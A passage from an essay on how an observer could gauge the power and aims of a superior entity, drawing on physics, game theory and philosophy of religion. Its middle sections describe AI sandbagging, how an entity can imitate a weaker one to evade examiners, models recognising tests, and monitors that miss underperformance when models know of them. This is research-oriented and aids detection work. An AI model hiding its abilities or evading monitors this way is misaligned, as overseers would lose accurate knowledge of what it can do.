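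2E / (πħ)

such changes each second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. By Einstein's formula E = mc², one kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If the computer could devote all of this to its work, it would perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ steps a second. By Lloyd's calculation, it could also store about 10³¹ bits. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, which would be hotter than the centre of the Sun.

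In a 2002 paper, Lloyd extended the argument to the observable universe, estimating that everything in it can have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ steps since the Big Bang. This limit rules out some computations. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could run Legg's predictor on 100 bits in less than 400 years, but after 200 bits the predictor would need about 10¹²¹ steps to guess the next bit, about ten times as many as the whole universe could have performed so far.

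Lloyd's figures limit how many steps an entity can take, but an observer usually wants to know what it can achieve. She can work out a limit on that only if she knows the fewest steps the achievement requires. Working out perfect chess, for example, does not require following every possible game, because many games pass through the same positions. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that a typical game can go in about 10¹²⁰ ways, and Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would take around 10⁶⁹ seconds to follow them all one by one. But there are only about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and the computer could take a thousand steps for each in about a thousandth of a second, although it would not have nearly enough memory to record the results. AlphaZero plays better than any human and examines only a tiny fraction of the positions.

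Lloyd's limit also rises with the amount of matter and energy the entity controls, so an observer would need to know that amount to apply the limit.

### Searching galaxies for waste heat

Astronomers have looked for signs of how much energy alien civilisations use. In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a civilisation that surrounded its star with machinery to collect starlight would have to get rid of the energy after using it, or the machinery would keep getting hotter. Machinery at about room temperature would glow mostly in the infrared, at wavelengths of around ten millionths of a metre. In 1964, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev called a civilisation Type III if it uses as much power as a whole galaxy produces.

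The largest search for such civilisations used data from WISE, a NASA space telescope that mapped the sky in infrared light. In 2015, Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues reported examining about 100,000 galaxies. None was turning more than 85% of its starlight into this kind of infrared radiation. Only 50 were bright enough in the infrared for the figure to exceed 50%. These included Arp 220, a pair of merging galaxies whose dust absorbs the light of many new stars and gives it off as heat.

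Dust can therefore be mistaken for a civilisation. The astronomer Michael Garrett checked 93 of the project's candidates against radio observations, because star formation produces both radio waves and infrared light. The two were related much as they are in ordinary galaxies. He concluded that Type III civilisations are either very rare or absent from the nearby universe.

These limits still allow for enormous energy use. A galaxy like ours produces roughly 10³⁷ watts of starlight, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. A civilisation that used 85% of the starlight would use about 4 × 10²³ times as much power as humanity does. An entity that took the entire output of one star like the Sun would use about 19 trillion times as much power as we do, but it would change less than one part in twenty billion of the galaxy's light, so this search could not have found it.

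The search also measures energy use rather than capability. A civilisation might be able to enclose every star in its galaxy but see no reason to. Energy use is a poor guide to intelligence too, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a hundredth of what an electric kettle uses. If an entity's power came from good planning or from persuading people to help it, an observer could learn very little about it from its waste heat.

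### Ceilings and unknown physics

An upper limit from physics holds only if the entity obeys the physics that the observer knows. In 1862 the British physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, set a limit on the age of the Sun using the best theory of his day, which was that its heat came from matter falling together under gravity. He considered it almost certain that the Sun had lit the Earth for less than 500 million years. The Sun is in fact about 4.6 billion years old. His calculations were reasonable, and he allowed for "sources now unknown to us", but nobody yet knew about nuclear fusion, which powers the Sun.

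Lloyd's limit is probably safer than Kelvin's because it relies on a general principle of quantum mechanics rather than a list of known fuels. The waste-heat searches rely on the conservation of energy, which is at least as well tested, but also on more doubtful assumptions about how a civilisation would get rid of its heat. For instance, it might radiate the heat at much longer wavelengths, where WISE could not detect it.

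Fox argues that no machine, however intelligent, could transcend the laws of physics. He is otherwise wary of claims about what machines will never do, and mentions a 1997 prediction that none would beat a top professional at Go. He supports this one with an argument from Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett that if a supposedly non-physical event affected the physical world, people would just call it a new kind of physical event. This makes his claim hard to refute, but also hard for an observer to use. If an entity did something that present theories forbid, physicists would revise the theories and conclude that it had obeyed the laws of physics all along. No machine can break the true laws, but Fox grants that people may never fully know them.

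Even those laws might not apply to every entity. If someone is running our universe as a simulation, our physics is part of the program, and the computer running it may be in a world with different laws. Lloyd's figures would still limit any computer built inside the simulation, but we couldn't use them to work out the limits of the computer running it.

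## Superior power that an observer cannot detect

An observer may not notice that an entity is stronger than she is, let alone find the upper limit of its power, if its power makes no difference to anything she sees or if it is hiding what it can do.

### Games in which power makes no difference

In his book *Superior Beings*, Brams looked for useless power in the simplest games that involve conflict. Each of two players has two options, so there are four possible outcomes, and each player ranks them from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) without ties. Seventy-eight such games differ in structure. In 21 of them both players like the same outcome best, and in the other 57 they don't. Brams then considered three kinds of power that a superior being might have:

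- With moving power, it can keep switching between its options, in turn with the other player, until the other player has to stop.
- With staying power, it can put off its choice until the other player has chosen, after which they take turns to move.
- With threat power, it can carry out a threat that hurts both sides, so that the other player will believe the threat next time. Brams associates this with immortality, because a being that never dies can always expect a next time.

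The textbook chapter *Theory of Moves* counts moving power as effective if a player does better by having it than by facing an opponent who has it. One of its examples is a game called Alternative, in which moving power is useless. Here an entity plays it against a person:

| | Person picks left | Person picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Entity picks top | Entity 2, person 4 | Entity 4, person 1 |
| Entity picks bottom | Entity 1, person 2 | Entity 3, person 3 |

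Suppose they take turns switching, so that play moves around the table from top right to top left, bottom left, bottom right and back again. If the entity never tires, the person must eventually stop on one of her turns, at top right or bottom left. She prefers bottom left, but that is the worst outcome for the entity. The entity therefore does better to stop at bottom right, which both players rank 3. If instead the person never tires, the entity must stop at top left or bottom right, and it again chooses bottom right. An observer who saw them stop there could not tell which player would have outlasted the other.

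Brams found at least one kind of power effective in 26 of the 57 games and none in the other 31. He concludes that a superior being is more often powerless than not in games of this sort. He calls the result undecidability, but "undetectable superiority" is a clearer name because the result differs from the undecidability in Turing's theorem.

The figure of 31 counts types of game. It doesn't tell us how often people would find themselves in each type. If an observer played five games with a superior being, each picked at random from the 57, the chance that power would be ineffective in all of them is

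(31/57)⁵ ≈ 0.048,

or about 5%. She would usually meet a game in which power mattered, although a single good result for the being might look like luck, and the being might get to choose the games. The result also covers only what she can learn from the outcome of a game. An entity that moved a planet would give itself away whatever game it was playing.

### The Revelation Game

Brams (1982), in *Belief in God*, used the same kind of game to ask whether a superior being would let people know that it exists. The being can reveal itself or stay hidden, and a person can believe in it or not. Brams assumes that the being mainly wants the person to believe, and that it would also prefer to stay hidden. The person mainly wants her belief or lack of belief to fit the evidence, and would also prefer to believe. These goals fix the whole ranking:

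| | Person believes | Person does not believe |
|---|---|---|
| Being reveals itself | Being 3, person 4 | Being 1, person 1 |
| Being stays hidden | Being 4, person 2 | Being 2, person 3 |

Staying hidden is better for the being whatever the person does. If she believes, it gets 4 instead of 3, and if she doesn't, it gets 2 instead of 1. The person's better choice depends on what the being does. But if she knows how it ranks the outcomes, she can work out that it will stay hidden, and her best reply is not to believe. That outcome is worth 2 to the being and 3 to her. Both would have preferred the being to reveal itself and the person to believe, which is worth 3 to the being and 4 to her.

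Omniscience would not help the being, because it would stay hidden whatever it foresaw the person doing. If the person could foresee the being's choice, or if the being had to choose first, it would reveal itself, because she would then believe and both would do better. Brams rejects both scenarios as implausible, partly because an agnostic doesn't know whether there is a being to choose first.

The person can't tell whether the being is hiding or does not exist. If she is sure that a being with these preferences would hide, silence has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so by the odds formula it should not change her opinion. This is hard to reconcile with her ranking, which counts unbelief as confirmed when nothing appears. A reader who commented on a later version of the game objected that a lack of evidence for God is not evidence that there is none. Brams takes unbelief in the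 game to mean suspending judgement, which answers the objection but makes it odd to talk of confirming unbelief.

The prediction also depends on the game's rules. In *The revelation game* (Brams, 2011), the players take turns, starting with a hidden being and a person who doesn't believe. If the being reveals itself, the person will start to believe. The being would then like to hide again, but it foresees that the person would stop believing, which would leave it with a payoff of 2 instead of 3. It therefore reveals itself and stays revealed.

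The prediction changes again if the being has moving power. It can keep appearing and disappearing until the person has to stop, either at not believing in a revealed being, which she ranks 1, or at believing in a hidden one, which she ranks 2. She chooses to believe without evidence, which gives the being its best outcome. Because moving power is effective here, the Revelation Game is not one of the 31 games in which power is useless. A being can't literally undo a revelation, but Brams suggests that old revelations lose their force as people forget or begin to doubt them. He compares the cycle to periods of religious revival and decline.

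A small change in the being's preferences would remove the problem. If it preferred to reveal itself to a person who believes, revelation and belief would be the best outcome for both players. Brams bases his ranking on the God of the Hebrew Bible, who wanted faith and demonstrations of it, but he admits that what God would want is probably the hardest question to answer, and he invites readers to try other rankings. The game shows how a powerful being could have a good reason to leave no evidence of itself, but it is not evidence that any being has those preferences.

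### Why a superior being might act arbitrarily

In some of the games in *Superior Beings*, the being gains by choosing at random. Brams traces this to a conflict between God's wish to remain unknowable and people's wish to understand him.

A simpler game than his shows how it works. Each day the being does one of two things, and an observer tries to predict which. She wants to be right, and the being wants her to be wrong. If it does the first thing with probability p, she can always guess whichever is more likely, and she will be right with probability

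max(p, 1 − p).

If a being chose the first of two actions 70% of the time, an observer could predict its choices correctly 70% of the time. The being can limit her to 50% only by choosing as if it were tossing a fair coin, because any habit would give her an advantage. She could then study its individual acts for years and find no reason for any of them, even though it has a good reason for choosing this way.

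The observer can protect herself in the same way. If she tosses a coin to decide her guess, she will be right half the time however clever the being is, unless it can foresee the toss. A clever being and a foolish one would then have the same record against her, so she could not tell them apart by their results.

Brams uses the idea to discuss the problem of evil, or why a good and all-powerful God would allow suffering. If God sometimes acts arbitrarily to stay unknowable, some suffering may have no further explanation. Brams adds that such a being need not be vindictive, since its apparent cruelty could come from caprice. That seems a weak defence of a benevolent God, who would presumably weigh people's suffering against his own wish for privacy. It is a better argument about what observers can infer, since a being that looks random may be random or may be strong enough to have a use for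 randomness.

### Whether game theory can handle unequal minds

Brams returned to the subject in *Divine Games* (2024). According to a summary by the publisher, Penguin, he argues that people should keep an open mind about whether a superior being exists if its behaviour would be indistinguishable from a human's.

A review of that book, Open's *Playing with God*, doubts that game theory applies to such a being. Game theorists usually assume that each player knows the other's options and preferences, knows that the other knows this, and so on. A god would know things that nobody else could know, which breaks the assumption. Game theorists have ways to handle missing information. For example, a bank that can't tell which borrowers will repay can sort them into types and offer each type different terms. The reviewer thinks this would be pointless against a being with foreknowledge, and concludes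 that game theory is for players "of equal or nearly equal intelligence".

That conclusion is too broad. Game theorists routinely analyse cases in which one side knows more than the other, as when a borrower knows more about his own finances than the bank does. In the Revelation Game, the being doesn't need to know anything about the person, because staying hidden is better for it whatever the person chooses. The person only needs to know how the being ranks the four outcomes.

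But the person is unlikely to know this about a god or a superintelligence, or to know all its options. If the being could put the belief into her head, it would get its favourite outcome at once and have no reason to play. A strongly uncontainable entity might well have an option she had never thought of. The reviewer also notes that Brams limits the being's omniscience and omnipotence, which makes the games easier to analyse but less like an encounter with a god. So the 31 games are not a sound basis for estimating how likely a real superior being is to go unnoticed. But even one of them is enough to show that superior power need not produce superior results.

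### When a failure might be deliberate

A being that wants to stay hidden could keep silent. It could also fail tests on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging.

In the example with ten levels of capability, the observer gave the entity a 60% chance of being able to pass the test at level 8, which it then failed. Suppose that an able entity would fail this test on purpose 30% of the time. An unable entity always fails, so after a failure the probability that it could have passed is

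(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.18/0.58 ≈ 31%.

The result depends heavily on how often an able entity would fail deliberately:

| Chance that an able entity fails on purpose | Chance that an entity that failed could have passed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 31% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 100% | 60% |

In the last row, the failure provides no evidence, because the observer ends up with the same 60% she started with. She would need a sound estimate of the left-hand column to use the test, and that estimate depends on what the entity would gain by hiding its ability.

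Whether repeating the test helps depends on how an able entity decides to fail. If it decides afresh each time, with the same 30% chance of failing on purpose, a second failure reduces the probability that it could have passed to 12%, and a third to 4%. But if the 30% is instead the chance that an able entity always fails on purpose, the probability would be 31% after a hundred failures, the same as after one.

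### Mahran's theory of concealment

Mahran's theory of evaluation, the source of the echo test with grey cards, also explains when an entity can hide an ability without being detected. Mahran groups together the inputs that an agent can't tell apart, and calls this grouping the agent's partition. If P(s) is how an input s appears to the agent, then s and s′ are in the same group when P(s) = P(s′). His one axiom is that an agent's reply depends on the input only through P(s).

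In one of his examples, the inputs are worked solutions to a problem. The reasoning in each is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a number from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible solutions. An examiner who reads only the final answers sorts the solutions into ten groups of two. An entity that also reads the reasoning can tell all 20 apart. Its partition refines hers, meaning that it makes every distinction she makes.

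Mahran proves that an entity in this position can behave exactly like any agent that sees only what the examiner sees. It can work out how each solution looks to the examiner, ignore the rest, and do what the weaker agent would do. Let h be the step that turns the entity's view into the examiner's, and let E be the rule by which the weaker agent chooses its reply. Then

E(h(P_entity(s))) = E(P_examiner(s)) for every input s,

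so the two always reply alike. In the example, the entity answers as if it had never read the reasoning.

Pretending to be stronger is harder, as the grey cards showed. If an entity misreads every 8 as a 3, the examiner will detect the error by trying both numbers where they need different replies.

An examiner who treats failure as a sign of concealment will therefore tend to suspect the wrong entities. Suppose she asks for a solution with the same final answer as the one she shows. The entity that misreads 8s will fail despite doing its best, while the one that secretly reads the reasoning can pass every time. Mahran recommends that any trial of a method for detecting concealment include examinees known to be honest but weak, to see how often the method wrongly flags them.

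The theory has demanding assumptions:

- The entity has no memory of earlier questions and always gives the same reply to the same input. If its replies are random, a weak entity may be lucky, but its chance of passing on both of two inputs that it can't tell apart is at most 1/4. Over five rounds the chance falls to at most 1 in 1,024.
- The examiner tries every input, which is impossible in practice.
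- The entity knows how the examiner sees things and can work out what the weaker agent would reply. The theorem shows that a successful imitation exists. It doesn't show that the entity could find it or would want to use it.

Mahran also counts copying as a way of telling inputs apart, so a language model that can repeat any text exactly counts as distinguishing all texts, however little it understands. The half of the theorem that exposes weak entities is therefore of little use for assessing such a model, whose wrong answers usually have causes other than a failure to tell inputs apart.

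### Why a sharper examiner helps only up to a point

The examiner could bring in a colleague who reads only the reasoning. Together they can tell all 20 solutions apart, so they can ask the entity for one that matches in both respects. An entity that wants to prove it reads the reasoning can then do so, which it could not do when the examiner worked alone.

But an entity that wants to hide the ability can keep returning solutions with valid reasoning, and it will then fail whenever the original was flawed. An entity that can't read the reasoning and always returns valid solutions will fail in the same cases. The two examiners can certify an ability that the first examiner could not, but they can't tell whether an entity that fails is unable or unwilling.

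Mahran proves that this holds for every examiner who sees only the entity's replies. If the entity copies a weaker agent exactly, even the sharpest examiner can't tell the two apart, because their replies are identical. This part of the theory is close to a truism, but it is still useful because people often respond to a doubtful test by writing harder questions, which can't expose an exact copy.

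Sharper examiners help when the imitation is imperfect. Suppose an entity poses as a weak student but makes mistakes that weak students never make. An examiner could catch it if she happened to ask a question that prompted one of those mistakes, could see that the mistake was odd, and knew how weak students usually go wrong. Without that knowledge, she would learn only that the entity is not the student she had in mind, because some honest agent would make exactly those mistakes.

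Similar examiners may share blind spots, which would make a panel of them hardly better than one examiner. Mahran cites 2025 research by Goel and colleagues, which found that AI judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

Evidence that the entity does not control is more promising. Suppose a machine writes a diary of what it did each night, and its owner can also read the electricity meter. If chess and bookkeeping use the same amount of electricity, the machine can pass off a night of chess as bookkeeping, but it can't pass off either as a night spent idle, because the meter would contradict the diary. Mahran proves that if an observer checks her sources against each other, an entity that controls one of them can make her confuse two situations only when all the other sources read the same in both. The result no longer holds if the entity can tamper with the meter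 too.

### Whether AI systems know that they are being tested

An entity that always hid its abilities from everyone could never openly use them. It would do better to hide them only during tests, but then it would have to recognise when it was being tested. By Mahran's axiom, an entity that can't distinguish a test from ordinary work must behave the same way in both.

Needham and colleagues measured this ability in 2025 by asking language models to distinguish tests of AI from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. For a randomly chosen test transcript and real one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had about an 83% chance of rating the test transcript as more likely to be a test. Guessing would give 50%, and the people in the study reached 92%. Both people and models did better with records of AI agents carrying out tasks than with ordinary chats. Those models are now more than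 a year old, and newer ones may well be better.

In another study from 2025, Schoen and colleagues looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Models took these actions less often when they were more aware of being tested, so a good result on such a test may exaggerate how well a model behaves at other times.

Even an imperfect ability to recognise tests makes each one less reliable, although it also makes concealment risky. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and underperforms whenever it does. If ten tests give it ten independent chances to slip up, the probability that it shows its real ability at least once is

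1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

One success is enough to raise the lower bound on the model's capability. If the model also misclassifies a fifth of its ordinary jobs as tests, it will do those jobs badly, and somebody may notice. But the ten tests may well share a feature that identifies them as tests, and the model would then be much less likely to miss one.

### Whether auditors can find hidden ability

In 2025, Taylor, Black and colleagues, working with the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how well auditors could detect concealed abilities in AI models. One team prepared five models, some of which were hiding abilities, and a second team could not reliably tell which. Studying the models' replies failed because the models hiding abilities imitated weaker ones too well, as one would expect from Mahran's theorem. Examining the models' internal workings was more promising but still unreliable.

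Further training worked better for bringing out hidden ability. After training on a single correct demonstration of a task, the models that had been hiding their ability performed at their full level. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know why it failed the first time, but one deciding whether to trust the model does.

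Some auditors read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Mahran reports an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025), who used another AI system to check both the reasoning and the answers for signs of deliberate underperformance. Among cases in which the models had successfully underperformed, the monitor wrongly approved between 2% and 6% when the models did not know about it, and between 16% and 36% when they did. It still caught most cases, but an auditor who relied on the first pair of figures would have overestimated how often it would catch a model that knew it was being monitored.

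Most of the models also became worse at underperforming when they tried to disguise it. Mahran suggests this is because a single computation produces both the reasoning and the answer, so changing one can disturb the other. Li and colleagues think the goals of underperforming and hiding it interfere with each other. Under either explanation, a more capable model might not have this difficulty.

Another way to detect deliberate underperformance is to damage the model slightly. Tice and colleagues added random noise to the weights of several language models, which are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and tested the models again. As the noise grew, honest models got steadily worse. Models that were underperforming on purpose sometimes improved, apparently because the noise disrupted the concealment before it disrupted the ability. In one set of tests, the improvement was statistically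 significant for all 17 combinations of model and benchmark.

Tice and colleagues have less evidence for a case closer to what auditors fear, in which nobody had told the model to underperform. It comes from one model, Mistral Large, whose score on 30 school-level maths problems rose from about 67% to 100% in two runs with added noise. They also warn that the effect may be weaker on harder benchmarks, where the ability itself may be fragile. If so, the method would be least reliable for the abilities that auditors most want to know about. Mahran adds that a rise in the score does not show what caused it. He proposes checking whether the noisy model gives the same answers, right and wrong, as it would if it were not concealing anything.

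Adding noise to an entity or training it further can expose an exact imitation because this changes the entity, whereas Mahran's theorem applies to an unchanged one. Developers can test these changes on a copy of a model and discard it if something goes wrong. The crew in Lem's *Solaris* had only one ocean to experiment on and could not replace it if their X-rays altered it.

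## Inferring the aims of a being one does not understand

An observer who had somehow measured an entity's full capability would still not know what it wanted. People usually work out each other's aims by a method that Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. The observer treats the agent as rational and works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. She then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone who sees her neighbour running towards a bus assumes that he can see the bus and wants to catch it, so she expects him to wave at the driver.

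Inferring an agent's aims from its actions requires a lot of information about the agent. A man who throws petrol on a fire may want it to spread, or he may want to put it out and think the can holds water. He may also know that it is petrol and want the fire out, but be too drunk to realise that petrol will feed it. His neighbours can usually tell which, because they know what people tend to see, want and get wrong. An observer of an alien ocean doesn't know what it can perceive, so she can't work out what it believes. She can't take its purpose as given, because that is what she is trying to find out, and she has no independent reason to think that it is rational.

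### One choice with three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, worked out how bad this problem is. They were interested in computer programs that learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and all its biases. What the agent does in every situation is its policy, π, so

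p(R) = π.

The observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that she knows it completely and could already predict everything the agent will do.

Suppose an enormous machine comes to a village. It can go round the village or straight through, and it goes round.

| What the machine wants | Value of going round | Value of going through | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| To spare the village | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value |
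| To destroy the village | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Always turns at this point |

The second machine is anti-rational, meaning it reliably does what is worst by its own standards. All three machines go round the village. An observer trying to choose between the first two is like someone who knows that two numbers multiply to 6 and wants to know if they are 2 and 3 or −2 and −3.

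Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy. Observing more of a being's behavior therefore can't settle what it wants. Brcic and Yampolskiy include this result in their survey among the proven limits that come from observational equivalence.

Someone who wanted to please the entity would have no reliable way to do so. Suppose she can give it one of two gifts, each worth between −1 and 1 to it. The one she picks may be worth −1 and the other 1, so she may fall short of the best choice by 2. Tossing a coin would reduce the worst average shortfall to 1, the lowest she can guarantee. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem of this kind, under which no course of action can guarantee a shortfall of less than half the worst possible.

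### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, but simplicity barely separates some explanations of a machine's aims. Suppose a machine always spares villages. The explanation that it wants to destroy them and always fails seems perverse, but written as a program, it is hardly longer than the explanation that the machine wants to spare them and succeeds, since it only adds two minus signs.

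Even a few extra bits can matter, because one common rule halves a theory's starting probability for each one. If the minus signs took ten bits, the rule would favour the kindly machine by 1,024 to 1. But this advantage depends on the language in which the theories are written. Suppose a language has one built-in command for taking the option that the agent values least, and another for counting the houses destroyed. Describing the destructive machine then takes no minus signs, and describing the kindly one takes two. Because the rule's preference can reverse with a change of language, it is a poor guide to what the machine will do.

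The explanation that the machine has no aims is also simple. It can use any shorthand that the other explanations use, so it doesn't need to list everything the machine does. "It does whatever a machine that wanted to spare villages would do" is short, and it doesn't say that this machine wants anything. Every explanation has to produce the machine's policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy's shortest description, and the explanation without aims is close to that length.

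For people, Armstrong and Mindermann go further, arguing that the explanation most of us would accept is much longer than the silly ones. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of a person's wants and biases would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, so the account would contain information about whoever was giving it. This part of the argument is a conjecture and may not carry over to an entity with few biases, but the trouble with the minus signs and the habits would remain.

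People still often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One might be that someone who screams when he touches a stove did not want to be burned. People probably get these assumptions from being human, and the assumptions may not hold for an ocean on another planet.

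The result is less alarming for an observer who only wants to know what the entity will do. If she knew its whole policy, all the explanations would agree about its behaviour. But she has seen it at only five villages, and there is a sixth. There, the machine that spares villages will turn away and the machine with a habit may not, so watching helps her tell those two apart. The perfectly anti-rational machine will keep turning away, and she can treat it as harmless as long as nobody repairs its planner.

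A perfectly anti-rational mind would also be odd, because it would have to rank its options as well as a rational mind does to pick the worst one every time. A muddled mind could not do this, since it would sometimes choose well by accident. So it seems reasonable to assume that a competent entity wants roughly what its actions bring about, although this is an assumption about minds that an observer could not have learned from watching the entity.

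### The evil-god challenge

Philosophers of religion have long debated a similar ambiguity. The evidential problem of evil starts from the premise that a perfectly good, all-powerful and all-knowing god would allow suffering only for a good enough reason. Much suffering seems to have no such reason, so such a god probably does not exist.

*The evil-god challenge* (Law, 2010) asks theists to imagine a god as powerful and knowing as their own but perfectly evil. Most people dismiss this god because the world contains too much love, laughter and other good. Law asks why the world's suffering does not count equally against a good god. Philosophers have discussed versions of this idea since at least the 1960s.

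Theists have explanations for suffering, and in a short statement of the challenge, Law, in *A New Problem of Evil*, turns them round:

- A good god gives people free will because moral goodness is impossible without it, and some people misuse it. An evil god gives people free will because moral evil is impossible without it, and some people waste it on kindness.
- A good god needs regular laws of nature so that people can help each other, and the same laws produce earthquakes. An evil god needs them so that people can hurt each other, and the same laws produce rainbows.
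- A good god allows suffering because it builds character. An evil god gives people children to love because they will suffer more when the children die.

The second machine in the village wanted destruction but was very bad at causing it. Law's evil god is perfectly rational and allows good things in the world because greater evils require them. The two arguments fit opposite aims to the same facts in different ways.

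A third candidate is an indifferent god. In his *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* (1779), Hume has a character argue that a mixture of good and bad is poor evidence for a purely good or purely malicious first cause, and that an indifferent one is far more probable. If an observer starts out thinking the three equally likely, and gives a world as mixed as ours a 1% chance under a good god, 1% under an evil god and 20% under an indifferent one, she should then give the indifferent god a probability of 20/22, or 91%. If the theist's explanations raise the first figure to 20% and Law's copies of them raise the second to 20%, each god's probability returns to one third. The mixture of good and bad then no longer counts against a good god, but it also no longer helps her infer what any god wants.

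One reply, from Hendricks (2018) in *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge*, accepts this and argues that Law has not shown that belief in an evil god is unreasonable, because his case depends on our failing to think of evil reasons for good things. Hendricks compares this to looking for a rabbit in a garden. Someone with good eyes who sees no rabbit in a small, open garden can conclude that there isn't one. But the range of possible reasons may be infinite, parts of it are closed to us, and our ethical insight is poor.

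Hendricks has answered the challenge as Law first put it, but his answer implies that the state of the world does not count against a god of limitless cruelty, which would worry most observers. Hendricks says theists can prefer the good god on other grounds, such as the long practice of a religious community or the ontological argument, which tries to prove from the idea of a greatest possible being that one exists. Law thinks an argument similar to the ontological one would prove a greatest possible evil being. Whoever is right, nobody has an ontological argument that an alien civilisation would be kind.

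### When failing to see a reason is evidence

Hendricks's reply belongs to a family of views called sceptical theism, which hold that even if God exists, we should not expect to understand his reasons. People can accept this without believing in God. The modern form of sceptical theism goes back to a 1984 paper by the American philosopher Stephen Wykstra, who proposed a condition for when an appearance is good evidence. In the simple version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, a person can reasonably believe something because of what she sees only if she can reasonably think that she would probably have seen something else if the belief were false.

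Suppose a doctor drops a needle, picks it up, looks at it and says it has no germs on it. This is unreasonable, because the needle would look the same to him if it were covered in germs. Wykstra thinks we make the same mistake when we see no reason for God to allow some terrible event and conclude that there is none. He compares the gap between our minds and God's to the gap between an infant's mind and its parents', since an infant can't see why its parents let a stranger stick a needle in its arm.

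The odds formula gives a more graded answer. Let r be the chance that the observer misses a reason when there is one. If there is no reason, she certainly won't see one, so her failure to see a reason multiplies the odds that there is none by 1/r. Those odds rise tenfold when r is 10%, as with a rabbit on a small lawn, but only by about 5% when r is 95%.

She may see a hundred such events, though. If she had a separate 5% chance each time of spotting a reason, a hundred failures would multiply the odds by

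(1/0.95)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 170.

Sceptical theists answer that the chances may not be independent. If r is 95% because there is a 95% chance that this god's reasons are always hidden and a 5% chance that they are always visible, then a hundred failures multiply the odds by 1.05, just as one does. The first failure rules out a god whose reasons are always visible, and later failures add no further evidence. The same problem arises with repeated failures on a test when an entity might always be failing on purpose.

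Critics have complained that Wykstra's condition rules out ordinary reasoning from experience. If a child has slept at nap time every day for three months, her parents can reasonably expect her to sleep today. But her past record would be the same even if she stayed awake today. Wykstra and a colleague therefore restated the condition in terms of probability. Their version requires the parents' evidence to be improbable if the child is awake today. It plausibly is, because a child who refuses naps would probably have refused one before.

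The comparisons that make the view attractive are a greater weakness, at least for an observer who doesn't know what an entity wants, because they involve beings whose aims are known. A novice who sees a grandmaster give away a piece is right to suspect a hidden reason, but only because she knows the grandmaster is trying to win. The comparison with an infant and its parents works because most parents love their children. If the observer doesn't know the entity's aim, the possibility that it has hidden reasons gives her no more cause to expect good ones than bad ones. The condition also gives us reason not to be complacent. If an entity has been near us for years and we see no sign of a hostile plan, that should reassure us only to the extent that we would have noticed one.

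Hidden reasons also make it hard to know how to act. If the machine lets a village burn, and may have an excellent reason, it is unclear whether anyone should put out the fire. Some sceptical theists reply that God's reason may be for *permitting* an evil rather than for the evil itself. A parent may let a child neglect her homework so that she learns responsibility, and this doesn't require the child to fail. On this view, an observer could fight the fire without spoiling the machine's plan. That seems right for some plans, but the observer would have to know something about the machine's plan to be sure it was one of them.

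### Whether to believe what the being says

Asking an entity about its aims may not reveal them, because it could lie. Wielenberg (2010), in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, argues that sceptical theists can't rule out that God does so. They hold that being unable to think of a reason for God to allow an evil doesn't entitle them to conclude that he has none. By the same reasoning, they can't conclude that he has no reason to lie to them. Wielenberg infers that they cannot know anything for which God's word is the only evidence, such as that believers will have eternal life.

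Wielenberg argues that sceptical theists must either accept this or give up their answer to the problem of evil. The difficulty extends to commands, because they can't consistently decide which ancient commands really come from God by asking whether he would have any reason to give them. Many believers do decide this way, and set aside a ban on cooking a goat in its mother's milk if they see no point in it.

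One objection is that a god might have good reason to lie and still never do it. Law (2014), in *Erik Wielenberg's argument re sceptical theism defended and developed*, answers by restricting the argument to reasons the god would certainly act on, which could also be beyond our understanding. The problem of evil already relies on there being such reasons, because one of its premises is that a good god would certainly prevent pointless suffering.

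Segal (2011), in *Sceptical theism and divine truths*, gives a better reply, that a believer's trust in God need not depend on having searched for a reason he might lie and found none. She may trust him because assertions in general are mostly true, because his past assertions were true, or because lying is wrong and God is morally perfect. Some philosophers hold that we are entitled, without further argument, to believe what we are told until something counts against it.

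Law thinks sceptical theists are not entitled to trust what God tells them. He imagines that Sally secretly draws a ball from an urn before telling you something. She lies if the ball is black and tells the truth otherwise, and you have no idea what fraction of the balls are black. Normally you would be entitled to believe Sally, but once you know about the urn you are not, however honest people are in general. If b is the fraction of black balls, her statement is true with probability 1 − b, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who treated every fraction as equally likely would give her statement a probability of 1/2, and Law doubts that even this is justified. He thinks sceptical theists are in the same position with God, because they hold that we cannot know what reasons God might have, and so cannot say how likely God is to have a good reason to deceive us.

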